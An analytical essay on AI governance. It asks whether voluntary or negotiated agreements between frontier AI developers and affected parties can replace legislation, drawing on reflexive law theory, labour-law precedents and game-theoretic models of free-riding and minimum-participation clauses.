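# Can negotiated agreements between AI developers and affected parties substitute for statute?

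## What it would mean for an agreement to replace a law

Governments usually control dangerous products by statute, a rule that a legislature passes and that binds everyone in its scope, whether or not they agree. In a negotiated agreement, two or more parties bargain over a set of obligations. Any of them can refuse to sign, and the agreement binds only those that sign. In some fields, such agreements take the place of a statute.

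In AI both routes are still open. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of the safety rules they follow are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn such practices into legal requirements. Some people in industry and government treat the voluntary rules as a stopgap until legislatures act. Others hope that agreements will make much of that legislation unnecessary. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of agreement and who the parties are.

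### Four arrangements

A unilateral commitment is a promise that a company writes and can change on its own. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes as a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The chief executive and a designated member of staff propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that is part of the company's own governance. Anthropic promises to publish each change by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, none of which required the consent of anyone outside the company. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

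A negotiated agreement requires a counterparty. By July 2026 the US government was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models (Stan 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). At the end of September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The companies could have refused to sign, but their counterparty was the President, not a group of people affected by the models.

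Some agreements are backed by a statute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a separate Code of Practice details how they can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen companies that had signed by December 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act.

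California's Senate Bill 53 is a statute, so it applies to large frontier developers whether or not they agree to it. Each one "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk.

In practice, these arrangements differ in how easily a company can leave them. Anthropic can leave a unilateral commitment by editing it. A signatory can leave the White House accord with some embarrassment. A company that leaves the European Code loses one way of complying but still has the duty to comply. To escape Senate Bill 53, a developer would have to get the law repealed, win in court, or stop the activities that bring it within the law's scope.

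### Safety frameworks and the Seoul summit

Frontier developers have made most of their promises about catastrophic risk in their safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments. The developer picks a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models against it, typically during training and before and after release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer applies safeguards named in advance, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and filters on what users can obtain. Many frameworks also commit the developer to holding back the release or stopping development if the safeguards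 are not good enough.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that existed in December 2025. All twelve included deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework dealt more with malware and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophe.

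Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Frameworks became an industry norm through the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments sought by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories came from several continents and included Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

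The Seoul text was something of a bargain between companies and governments, but it obliged each company to write a document alone. Under the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, companies define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach later if they give reasons in public. The signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all," civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, so a company could comply by explaining that these groups take no part.

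A safety framework is not yet an agreement with anyone, because the developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and rewrites the policy when it sees fit. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI against criteria from political theory, including whether affected people can challenge decisions and get them overridden. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers received the lowest grade, "failing", on that criterion. Rost stresses that the ratings are one analyst's judgments, but the frameworks leave little room for a different reading on this point. How well companies keep their commitments is a separate question, since an outsider can audit a commitment without being a party to it.

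### Who could bargain, and with what

Affected parties are people who bear the effects of an AI system without controlling it. Being affected gives nobody a seat at the table. A developer has a reason to bargain with people who can withhold something it needs, and the groups differ a great deal in what they hold:

- Workers can withhold labour. A developer's own researchers are probably in the strongest position, since they are few and hard to replace. Most of the workers whose jobs AI changes are employed elsewhere, by firms that buy the systems, and a strike there puts pressure on the buyer and only indirectly on the developer.
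- Writers, artists, publishers and other creators can withhold new work, and permission to train on it. This is worth less for material that developers have already copied, and it depends on whether copyright law requires permission in the first place.
- Communities near data centres can hold up land, planning consent and connections to water and electricity. They have this leverage mainly before construction, and a developer can often try the next town.
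- Users can withhold their custom. A bank or a health service can write conditions into a large contract. A single subscriber can cancel, which matters to a developer only if many others cancel too.

That leaves the general public, which bears the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks address. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used a chatbot, sold a photograph to a developer or lived near a data centre. The public has no union, and no obvious representative or leverage in a negotiation with a company. A trade union could in principle bargain over biological weapons on everyone's behalf, but its members would bear the cost of a strike while the whole world shared the benefit, so they seem unlikely to put this ahead of pay and job security.

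Members of the public do have votes, which they can withhold from politicians, and this is the ordinary route to a statute. An elected government could also negotiate an agreement on the public's behalf, as the White House might say it did in September 2026. This idea has some merit, but a government weighs safety against other aims, such as keeping ahead of foreign rivals, and people outside the negotiations have no separate chance to refuse the terms. Unlike any other negotiator, a government can also legislate. If the companies agree because of that power, the agreement depends on the possibility of a statute, even where none exists.

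### Replace, precede or fill in

People who favour agreements may be claiming that agreements can replace statute, precede it, or fill in its details. Each claim needs different evidence, and a speaker can switch between them without noticing.

In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI came close to claiming that agreements can replace law. The company wanted a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and the private sector, along with protection from state laws (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* reports that companies would share data voluntarily in return for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" then before state legislatures. The federal government could override state laws and still pass its own, so OpenAI was not asking to avoid all legislation,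 but what it offered in return was voluntary. The accord of September 2026 points the same way. Duball reads it as a decision that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but finds that other questions remain unanswered.

The Nordic countries are the standard example of agreements replacing a law. Most rich countries set a minimum wage by statute, but Sweden and Denmark have no general statutory minimum. Trade unions and employers there set pay floors in collective agreements instead. These agreements cover most employees, so defenders of bargaining can cite them as a substitute for statute across whole economies.

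The more modest claim that agreements can precede statute has been more common in AI. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), negotiated under President Biden, companies said they meant their promises to last until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" took effect. At the Seoul summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the new pledges but thought they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, expected them to "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes both. More recently, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for AI legislation and the steps that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, was already taking towards them.

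The record on this claim is mixed. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks were a foundation for Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules, which is roughly the sequence Hendrycks predicted. At the US federal level, however, the voluntary commitments of 2023 had led to another set of voluntary commitments by autumn 2026.

Under the third claim, the statute stays in place and the parties work out what it should mean in practice. For example, one measure of the European Code has signatories define measurable tiers of risk for each serious danger, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Legislators would struggle to write rules at that level of detail and keep them current. Legal theorists have a more general version of the idea, called reflexive law, in which law sets the procedures and leaves the substantive rules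 to the parties. But even if the Code works well, that will be little evidence that agreements can replace statute, because the AI Act backs it.

### Four tests

Comparing wage agreements in Sweden with a signing ceremony in Washington requires asking the same questions about both, and four questions are enough for most purposes.

Coverage is the share of workers, or of developers, that an agreement binds. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but only twelve had published a framework. The White House accord has six signatories. They do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which both signed at Seoul, or any Chinese developer.

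Enforcement depends on who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The independent audits in the White House accord would provide some checking. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the accord as a moral commitment, which no court will enforce but which may still influence a company that cares about its reputation.

Agreements also face the problem of free-riding outsiders, which are firms that stay out and gain from the restraint of those inside, for example by releasing a model while their rivals are still testing theirs. Coverage of 90 percent may be enough for a wage agreement but far too low for catastrophic risk, if the remaining 10 percent includes one capable and careless developer. According to Williams and Freund, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a commitment to pause development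 if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. It now lists some of the more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and has made certain promises conditional on what its competitors do. This is closer to an offer than most safety frameworks are, although Anthropic is addressing other developers and not the people at risk.

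Stringency is how demanding the agreed rules are, compared both with what a statute would plausibly require and with what the signatories would have done anyway. This test is easy to forget because weak terms make the other three easier to pass. When terms are weak, firms sign readily and seldom breach them, and outsiders have little to exploit. Statutes can also fail this test. Senate Bill 53 binds every large frontier developer in its scope, with no way to opt out, but each developer writes the thresholds it must comply with.

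## Legal theory: why law might set procedures and leave the rules to bargaining

The standard statement of reflexive law is Gunther Teubner's *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983). By then, hopes of planning society through legislation had faded, and deregulation was the fashionable alternative. Teubner, a German scholar of private law, wanted a third option. Calliess (2001), in *Lex Mercatoria*, calls the political core of the idea "regulated self-regulation" and notes that it can suit almost any politics, from free-market liberalism to communitarian socialism.

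According to this theory, legislatures know too little to write good detailed rules for complicated fields, but they may know enough to arrange a fair negotiation. This reason for preferring agreements doesn't depend on trusting companies or disliking government.

### Three ways to treat a contract

Teubner divides modern law into formal, substantive and reflexive law, and uses contracts to explain the difference. Under formal law, a court checks whether the parties really agreed, but not whether the terms are fair. The justification is individual freedom, so the state sets limits and lets private people decide what to do within them. Under substantive law, legislatures and courts set or alter the terms themselves to correct market outcomes. A statutory minimum wage is substantive law, and so is most of what people call regulation. Under reflexive law, the state shapes the bargaining process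 by trying to even up the parties' power and make them take account of effects on others. Within those limits, the parties can agree to whatever they like.

Formal and reflexive law both leave the terms to the parties, but formal law takes the existing distribution of power as given, so a strong party can dictate terms to a weak one. Reflexive law also involves continuing supervision. When a state delegates a public task to a private body, Teubner expects the state to monitor that body and to change the arrangements if it is not accountable enough. The theory therefore does not support letting AI developers write their own rules without supervision.

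### What a legislature can know

In 1978 the American scholars Philippe Nonet and Philip Selznick argued that law was becoming more "responsive", meaning both more purposeful and more open to participation. Teubner thought they had combined two separate developments. He expected purposeful regulation to reach its limits, while participatory procedure could keep growing. His argument draws on two German social theorists, Jürgen Habermas and Niklas Luhmann, who disagreed about a great deal but whose views converge on this point.

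Habermas describes two problems facing the state. It has to manage an economy too dense and contradictory for its officials' models. It also has to justify results that people once attributed to the market, and when a society no longer shares ultimate values, a fair procedure is the main justification left. Luhmann describes modern society as a set of specialised systems, such as the economy, science, education and law, each with its own way of working. These systems have become so complex that none can steer the rest, and each has to develop its own internal restraints.

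Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To control an outcome by law, a legislature needs a model of the activity that is good enough to predict how people in it will respond.
2. Specialised activities have outgrown any model that a legal system could build, even with help from social scientists.
3. Detailed rules therefore tend either to have no effect or to work at the cost of damaging the activity. Teubner's examples are education and welfare, where legal programmes fitted badly with the social life they were meant to improve.
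4. Designing a procedure takes less knowledge, because the legislature has to understand how the parties decide and can leave open what they should decide.
5. So the law should confine itself to organisation (who represents whom), procedure (how they reach decisions) and competences (what each body has the power to settle).

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is somewhat weak. A legislature that wants to even up two sides' power needs a way to tell when it has succeeded, and the obvious way is to check whether the results seem fair. That check requires some of the knowledge that the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary. It may not require much, though, because noticing that one side loses every negotiation is much easier than working out the right wage for every trade.

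Teubner calls this result "merely hypothetical", says that it rests on speculative and debatable assumptions, and asks for strong empirical testing. The only support he offers is illustrations from private law.

### Where bargaining works and where it fails

Teubner's most favourable example is collective bargaining between trade unions and employers, though he gives it only a few sentences. The law on bargaining mainly shapes how the two sides organise, what procedures they follow and what powers they have. It tries to balance their strength, and it affects pay and conditions only indirectly. Even here Teubner is cautious, saying that labour law has a reflexive "potential", and only "to some degree". The Nordic pay agreements would have made a stronger case.

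Teubner concedes that this approach had worked less well in consumer protection than in collective bargaining. Germany had tried to build a counterweight to business by fostering organisations to speak for consumers, including a network of advice centres and Stiftung Warentest, which tests products and publishes the results. The law left it to these organisations to say what was in consumers' interest. Teubner concludes that the strategy "necessarily fails" wherever inequalities of power and information persist despite attempts to correct them.

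As a fallback for these cases, the paper suggests that courts use broad standards such as good faith and public policy to work out what a properly functioning negotiation would have produced, and impose that. Teubner classes this as reflexive because the court imitates bargaining rather than pursuing a policy of its own. But the judge is still setting terms, and the parties may not notice much difference from substantive law. The paper admits that the method can easily turn into moralising, and that it is unclear whether courts could apply it competently.

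Another example, from the law of private organisations, is closer to current AI policy than either of these. The state would oblige an organisation to build an "organizational conscience", internal structures that make it sensitive to the harm it causes outside itself, but the organisation would have no counterparty to bargain with. California's Senate Bill 53, under which developers write their own rules, resembles this model much more than it resembles collective bargaining. Reflexive law can therefore describe quite a lot of AI regulation without supporting the idea that affected parties should negotiate the rules.

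### Blankenburg's objection

A year later, the sociologist Erhard Blankenburg attacked the theory in *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (1984). He argued that new procedures have historically added to substantive rules, not replaced them. When a statute leaves discretion to participatory bodies and supervising agencies, he said, they write detailed rules of their own. And once a procedure exists, people can go to court over whether somebody followed it, so judges start to make substantive law as well. On his view, procedural regulation is "a step in the door" for legal control of areas that previously had none.

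Blankenburg thought wise legislators had always used this technique when they first entered an unfamiliar field. Frederick the Great's Prussian code left much of its content to local powerholders, which reinforced the guilds' privileges and the gentry's hold over the rural population. That precedent is a reason to doubt that delegation will help the weaker side.

The objection about labour law is probably the most damaging. Blankenburg argues that the theory reverses the history of collective bargaining. Workers organised first, often in defiance of the law, and used strikes, slow-downs and boycotts to force managers to negotiate. Procedural law came later, largely to tame a struggle that was already under way. British unions were strong enough in the early 1970s to boycott the procedures of the Industrial Relations Act until the government withdrew it. German labour courts, which the Social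 Democrats and unions had set up in the 1920s to protect jobs, mostly came to hear cases from people who had already lost theirs and to award them money. Their wider effect was to add rules, because larger firms wrote more detailed internal ones to stay out of court.

Blankenburg was just as critical of the other illustrations. Consumer bodies got results mainly through publicity, and companies that feared a lawsuit usually feared the bad press more than the verdict. Internal advisory boards might make organisations more responsive or simply absorb protest, depending on who sat on them and what powers they had.

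Teubner (1984), in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, replied that the critique had mistaken reflexive law for procedural law in general. Reflexive law means procedures designed for social systems that reproduce themselves by their own rules and that outsiders can't steer directly. Such systems are black boxes to each other. A regulator sees what goes into a company and what comes out, and can learn from the pattern of its responses without understanding how it works inside. Teubner also denied having predicted that the mass of legal rules would stop growing. He expected the growth to continue, but thought the quality of the rules might change.

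This reply accepts the charge that reflexive law brings more law, and it doesn't dispute the labour history. If Blankenburg is right that unions had power before they had procedures, a legislature can't assume that a well-designed procedure will give power to people who lack it. And since both writers expect reflexive law to bring more law, neither supports the hope that agreements would spare AI developers from legislation. In the history Blankenburg describes, agreements seem to have preceded statutes or filled in their details rather than replaced them. The European Code of Practice roughly fits that pattern.

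### The idea in labour law

Labour lawyers took up the theory more than most. Rogowski's *Reflexive Labour Law in the World Society* applies it to employment protection, the settlement of workplace disputes and European employment policy. *The emergence of reflexive global labour law* (Rogowski 2015) extends "regulation of self-regulation" to the codes of conduct of multinational companies. These codes differ from the theory's best illustration, the collective agreement. A union can refuse to sign a collective agreement, whereas a company can usually adopt a code of conduct without anyone else's consent. In this respect, the code is more like a safety framework.

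In *Corporate Self-regulation*, the Canadian labour lawyer Harry Arthurs (2008) set out to examine whether reflexive labour law works, whether it is legitimate, and what it assumes. His *Private Ordering and Workers Rights in the Global Economy* gives a reason for doubt by offering a less flattering explanation of why states hold back from regulating. Some lack the will, because they fear that transnational companies will take their investment, tax revenue and jobs elsewhere. Others lack the imagination, because so many of the companies' activities lie outside their jurisdiction.

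Teubner sees legal restraint as a sensible response to the limits of law. If Arthurs is right, it may often be weakness. A state too nervous to set a rule for a large company seems unlikely to make that company bargain with its critics on equal terms. This is a reason to distrust some uses of the theory, but Arthurs does not reject it as a whole. He called reflexive labour law "a plausible and useful approach to the discipline" in an endorsement of Rogowski's book.

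In 1996, for example, the Dutch government replaced a labour act from 1919 with a Working Hours Act. *Adaptive and Reflexive Governance* (van der Meer, Visser and Wilthagen, 2005) presents the Act as a good case of reflexive governance. The Act sets standards for matters such as night work, Sunday work and rest periods. Unions and employers can agree to apply some of these standards more loosely, and an individual employer and its works council (a body that represents the staff) can then do the same. The government keeps an outer limit that nobody can bargain away, and the Labour Inspectorate monitors it. The design resembles a semi-mandatory statute, meaning a statutory rule that a collective agreement may replace but an individual contract may not.

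A 2001 evaluation found no major problems, partly because the parties had made little use of their freedom. It also found that some employee representatives knew little about the Act and did not examine managers' proposals critically. More than a third of the employees surveyed complained of problems with working hours. Van der Meer and colleagues agree with another Dutch author that a return to central control would not have solved these problems, and they may be right. But some representatives were poorly informed even though the country had established unions and works councils and the bargaining covered a subject that every employee understands from experience.

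### What bargaining needs, and what frontier AI has

Teubner's concession about consumers implies most of the conditions that a negotiation has to meet before the law can safely leave the rules to it. Both sides need organisations that can speak for them, roughly equal power, and access to the same information. Something also has to stop the stronger side from walking away. Van der Meer and colleagues draw a similar list from Dutch experience. They look for broad, concentrated interest groups in some balance of power, and a state that is confident enough to share decisions and strong enough to impose restraint when it has to.

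**Organised parties.** Frontier developers easily meet this condition, but the general public still has no representative. A legislature could create a body to speak for it, as Germany did for consumers. A budget and a spokesperson would help, but the body would have nothing to withhold from developers as leverage.

**Balanced power.** The labour precedent is weakest here, because collective bargaining law developed around workers who could already stop production. People at risk from an engineered pandemic have no equivalent power. The law would have to create leverage for them, for example by making a permission that a developer needs conditional on their consent. Van der Meer and colleagues expect strong interest groups to "colonise" a weak state and settle matters at the expense of outsiders. That danger is presumably greater when only one side is organised.

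**Shared information.** This is where the case for a fit is best. Developers know more than any legislature about what their models can do, and the facts change within months. A statute that had copied the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy would have been four revisions behind by the summer. In labour law, Estlund (2008), in *Rebuilding the Law of the Workplace in an Era of Self-Regulation*, describes a range of observers who thought that rapid changes in markets, technology and firms were loosening the grip of command-and-control regulation. AI gives that argument more force. It is a new field, too, so even Blankenburg might have advised a legislator to start with procedures. (Frequent revision is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company may also rewrite a promise because it has become inconvenient.)

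But whoever negotiates with a developer also knows less than it does. If a legislature with expert advisers can't judge whether a threshold for help with biological weapons is too lax, a union or a residents' group probably can't either. The law could narrow this gap in knowledge by requiring developers to disclose their test results, which a legislature can do without knowing what a good result would be. The group negotiating with the developer would still need expertise to interpret the results, and money to pay for it.

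Bargaining can also reveal information that only one side has. In a wage negotiation, the firm knows roughly what it can afford, the workers know what they will accept, and haggling reveals some of this. People exposed to a pandemic know how much risk they are willing to bear, but they have no private knowledge of whether a particular model could help someone cause one. Some of the relevant facts are unknown to everyone, including developers, and outside testing seems a much better way to discover those than negotiation. The comparison with wages works better for AI in the workplace, where employees who use a system every day may notice failures that its developer never sees.

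**Law that compels negotiation.** In discussing consumers, Teubner gives the legal system the task of compelling agreement, not just talks. Van der Meer and colleagues describe a 1994 European directive that comes close to this. It required multinational companies to negotiate with employee representatives over how they would inform and consult staff. If the talks failed, a set of minimum provisions applied anyway, so a company had less to gain by stalling.

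A similar default for frontier AI would require somebody to write substantive safety rules, but they would only have to be strict enough that a developer preferred to negotiate. A legislature could write such rules with fairly crude knowledge. A threat of legislation can have some of the same effect for as long as companies believe it. Without either, frontier developers are under little pressure to bargain, since the White House accord was voluntary and Senate Bill 53 does not require them to reach an agreement with anyone.

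Even an agreement that met all these conditions could harm people who were not party to it. Van der Meer and colleagues make this one of two tests for how far the state should step back, the other being how well anyone understands the problem:

| | Problem and solution fairly clear | Problem and solution complex or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Major risk to outsiders** | The state sets objectives and can impose sanctions | The state compares results, sets targets and gives outsiders guarantees |
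| **Minor risk to outsiders** | No steering | The state sets procedures (reflexive governance) |

These are pragmatic criteria, not findings, and the article concedes that few of its Dutch examples from the boom years had worked satisfactorily. But its authors are sympathetic to reflexive law, and one of them, Wilthagen, helped bring it into labour law. Even so, they reserve it for cases where outsiders have little to lose. Rules on how an employer uses AI to schedule shifts could reasonably sit beside working hours in the bottom right of the table. Thresholds for biological weapons belong in the cell above, where the authors would have the state set clear targets and timetables and guarantee protection for people not represented in the negotiations.

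## Economic models: when firms sign and when they free-ride

A company may sign a voluntary agreement if it expects that refusing would lead to a law. Economists have worked out, mostly for polluters, how much such a company should be willing to concede. Their reasoning also applies fairly well to AI developers when only one firm is involved.

### The price of avoiding a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a firm that negotiates with a regulator while a legislature waits in the background. If the talks fail, the legislature passes a law with some probability, p. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook, gives the firm's decision rule in its simplest form. The firm accepts if

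cost of the agreement ≤ p × cost of the law.

Suppose a statute would cost a developer 100 and has a 30 percent chance of passing. Refusing to sign costs the developer 30 on average, so it accepts any agreement that costs 30 or less. If the chance of a statute is 10 percent, it accepts only agreements that cost 10 or less.

This limit is on the firm's costs, so an agreement can produce more safety within it if it lets the firm use cheaper methods than a law would. If the law required ten units of safety work at 10 each, and an agreement let the developer do the same work for 6 each, its limit of 30 would cover five units instead of three. The limit also excludes anything the firm would do anyway to please customers, staff or investors.

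The regulator also shouldn't accept less than it could expect from pursuing the law. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the working-paper version of the model, finds that with one firm, some deal always suits both sides. A stronger threat generally produces a stricter deal, and a strong enough threat can produce the ideal one, though it doesn't always.

Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010) reaches a similar result, partly because the first cuts in pollution are the cheapest and do the most good. Both sides therefore prefer a certain, moderate cut to a gamble between a strict law and no law. Catastrophic risk may not work this way. If a developer puts in place only 30 percent of the security it needs to stop a foreign state from stealing its model, the state may steal the model anyway.

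An agreement also weakens when the threat of a statute fades. A deal that costs 25 is worth signing when the chance of a law is 30 percent, but at 10 percent the firm would do better to leave, unless a court would enforce the deal or leaving would hurt its reputation. This is a problem for anyone who wants both agreements and a promise of no legislation. OpenAI's 2025 proposal, for example, would have removed the threat of state laws, which is part of why a developer might concede anything in a voluntary partnership.

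Segerson and Miceli treat p, the probability of a law, as fixed. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, it depends on how hard the regulator works to persuade the legislature, which the firm can influence. If the firm adopts some safeguards on its own, the regulator has less to gain from a law. The regulator then makes less effort, the law becomes less likely, and the firm gets a softer agreement. This self-regulation makes society worse off if the regulator settles for an agreement, but better off if the regulator can only pursue a law or do nothing.

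Safety frameworks are self-regulation of this kind, so on this model they could do harm when they precede negotiation. However, this result disappears if the regulator can affect how strict the law is but not how likely it is. The model also does not account for legislators learning from what firms do, which is roughly what happened if company frameworks were a foundation for Senate Bill 53.

Most agreements with polluters are not legally binding. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models the case where the regulator can punish a breach only by seeking a law later. Firms give later costs less weight. If a firm counts next year's costs at 80 percent of this year's, it will comply with an agreement costing up to 80 to avoid a certain law costing 100. At 50 percent, it will comply only up to 50. A firm may still sign an agreement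 that costs more than its limit, with no intention of complying, to delay the law. AI developers probably discount the future heavily, since an extra year without regulation is worth a lot when rivals are close behind.

Lobbying weakens the threat of legislation by softening the law a firm would eventually face, but it also costs the firm money. Glachant shows that if an agreement could be perfectly enforced, a firm would accept terms stricter than the softened law, because signing saves it the cost of lobbying. This is an argument for agreements over statutes, but it depends on a degree of enforcement that AI agreements do not yet have.

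### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists have a similar theory, the "shadow of hierarchy", which holds that industries regulate themselves when a government could otherwise impose rules on them. Héritier and Eckert (2007), in *New modes of governance in the shadow of hierarchy*, tested this on European environmental policy in two industrial sectors. They found that the threat of government action did prompt industry to regulate itself. Once the industries had headed off legislation, however, the threat was weak, and market incentives explained the difference between the two sectors' performance.

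The threat of legislation may explain why firms sign agreements, but not whether they keep them. A legislature that drops a bill in return for a promise needs a way to bring the bill back if firms break the promise. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises research in which voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly.

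Even a credible threat to legislate can fail. In a London School of Economics discussion paper, Meyer describes how the European Commission tried to push the intermodal transport industry, which moves containers between ships, trains and lorries, to regulate itself. The Commission's threat looked very credible, and public bodies had fairly high control over the private process, but the threat proved counterproductive. This is only one case, but credibility, the theory's main condition, doesn't seem to be sufficient.

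### Five developers and one agreement

When several firms could sign an agreement, each would prefer that the others sign while it stays out. Suppose five similar developers consider an agreement to run expensive safety tests. Testing costs each signatory 10. Each signatory's testing is worth 4 to every developer, itself included, perhaps because an accident at any one of them would damage them all. If s developers sign, each signatory gets 4s − 10 and each outsider gets 4s. The last column of the table adds a competitive loss, explained below.

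| Developers that sign | Each signatory | Each outsider | All five together | Each signatory, with competitive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 | −18 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 | −11 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | no outsiders | 50 | 10 |

Signing costs a developer a net 6 however many others have signed, because it pays 10 and gets back only 4 of the benefit it creates. So nobody signs and everyone gets zero, although each would gain 10 if all five signed.

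One remedy is a clause that makes the agreement binding only once some minimum number of developers, k, have signed. A developer's refusal can then bring down the whole agreement, which can make signing worthwhile. The smallest k that can work is the cost of signing divided by the benefit, rounded up. Here that is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so k has to be at least 3.

With k set at 3, three developers sign and gain 2 each. None of them wants to withdraw, because its gain would return to zero. The other two stay out and gain 12 each, and neither wants to join, because a fourth signatory would get only 6. The agreement holds, but every developer would rather stay out, so the five may never settle who has to sign. With k at 4, the signatories get 6 each and the single outsider gets 16.

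When k is 5, no developer can free-ride by staying out, and each knows it would lose 10 by refusing. But the agreement now needs all five to sign. If one developer's costs are 25 instead of 10, the full agreement would leave it 5 worse off. It refuses, and the other four get nothing, though they could have gained 6 each from an agreement among themselves.

A developer with ordinary costs may also bluff. If it expects the other four to go ahead anyway, it can refuse to sign and collect 16 instead of 10. The clause therefore works only if the others are willing to abandon an agreement that would still benefit them. A statute covering all five has the same effect as setting k at 5, except that no developer can refuse. It needs a majority in the legislature, but not the fifth developer's consent.

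These figures assume that outsiders do signatories no harm, which is unlikely in a commercial race. Suppose each outsider reduces each signatory's payoff by 3. That payoff is then 4s − 10 − 3(5 − s), shown in the last column of the table. Three signatories would lose 4 each, so the smallest workable k rises from 3 to 4. If each outsider reduced the payoff by more than 6, even four signatories would lose, and only a unanimous agreement could work. A developer that promises to pause only if its rivals do is using an informal version of the same clause.

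The table leaves out the public. If each signature also spared the public harm worth 1,000, the developers' payoffs and choices would be the same. If signing cost each developer 25, no value of k would work, because each would lose 5 even if all five signed. A legislature could rescue that agreement by threatening a law that would cost each developer 30 on average. If it would accept nothing short of five signatures, each developer would prefer to sign and lose 5, and the legislature's demand would have the same effect as the clause.

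Legislatures may accept less than full participation, and in pollution control this can turn out reasonably well. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units. The government wants total emissions of 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. Each firm's profit depends on what both do:

- If both take part, each cuts 2 units and earns 96.
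- If one takes part, it cuts all 4 units and earns 84, while the other cuts nothing and earns 100.
- If neither takes part, both pay the tax and end up with 64.

In the stable outcome, one firm makes all the cuts because it still earns 84, compared with 64 under the tax. The target is met despite the free-riding, but at a higher total cost than under the tax, because one firm has to make the expensive cuts. A tougher target makes this outcome less secure. With a target of 12, the firm that acts alone earns 36, the same as under the tax, so it may not act.

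The example depends on one firm being able to make up for another's shortfall, as is true of many pollutants. This is much less true of dangerous AI models, because once a developer has released a model, extra testing by its rivals doesn't undo the release.

### Testing minimum-participation clauses

Almost all international environmental treaties contain a minimum-participation clause. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties that accounted for at least 55 percent of 1990 greenhouse gas emissions. An AI agreement could similarly require a minimum share of computing power as well as a minimum number of signatures, so that five small firms couldn't bring it into force without the leading developers.

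A low threshold might seem the practical choice, since it is easier to reach. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested this on 196 people, mostly students, in Hamburg. They put them in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round everyone had 20 tokens, and each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 to every member of the group, the same ratio of benefit to cost as in the game above. Before contributing, players could join a scheme that forced its members to put in everything. The groups played under one of three rules:

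| Rule | Rounds in which a scheme formed | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that fails | 53% | 12.4 |

The lower threshold produced smaller schemes, and the differences in how often schemes formed were not statistically significant. When the other three players had joined, outsiders contributed only 2.5 tokens on average. After a round with one outsider, players under the three-person rule were less likely to join again.

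The third rule tests for bluffing, since a player could refuse at first and hope that the other three would go ahead. All four joined in 35 percent of rounds under this rule, compared with 57 percent when there was no second chance. The lower rate is consistent with some players holding out, but the statistical evidence for the difference is weak, and average contributions under the two rules did not differ significantly.

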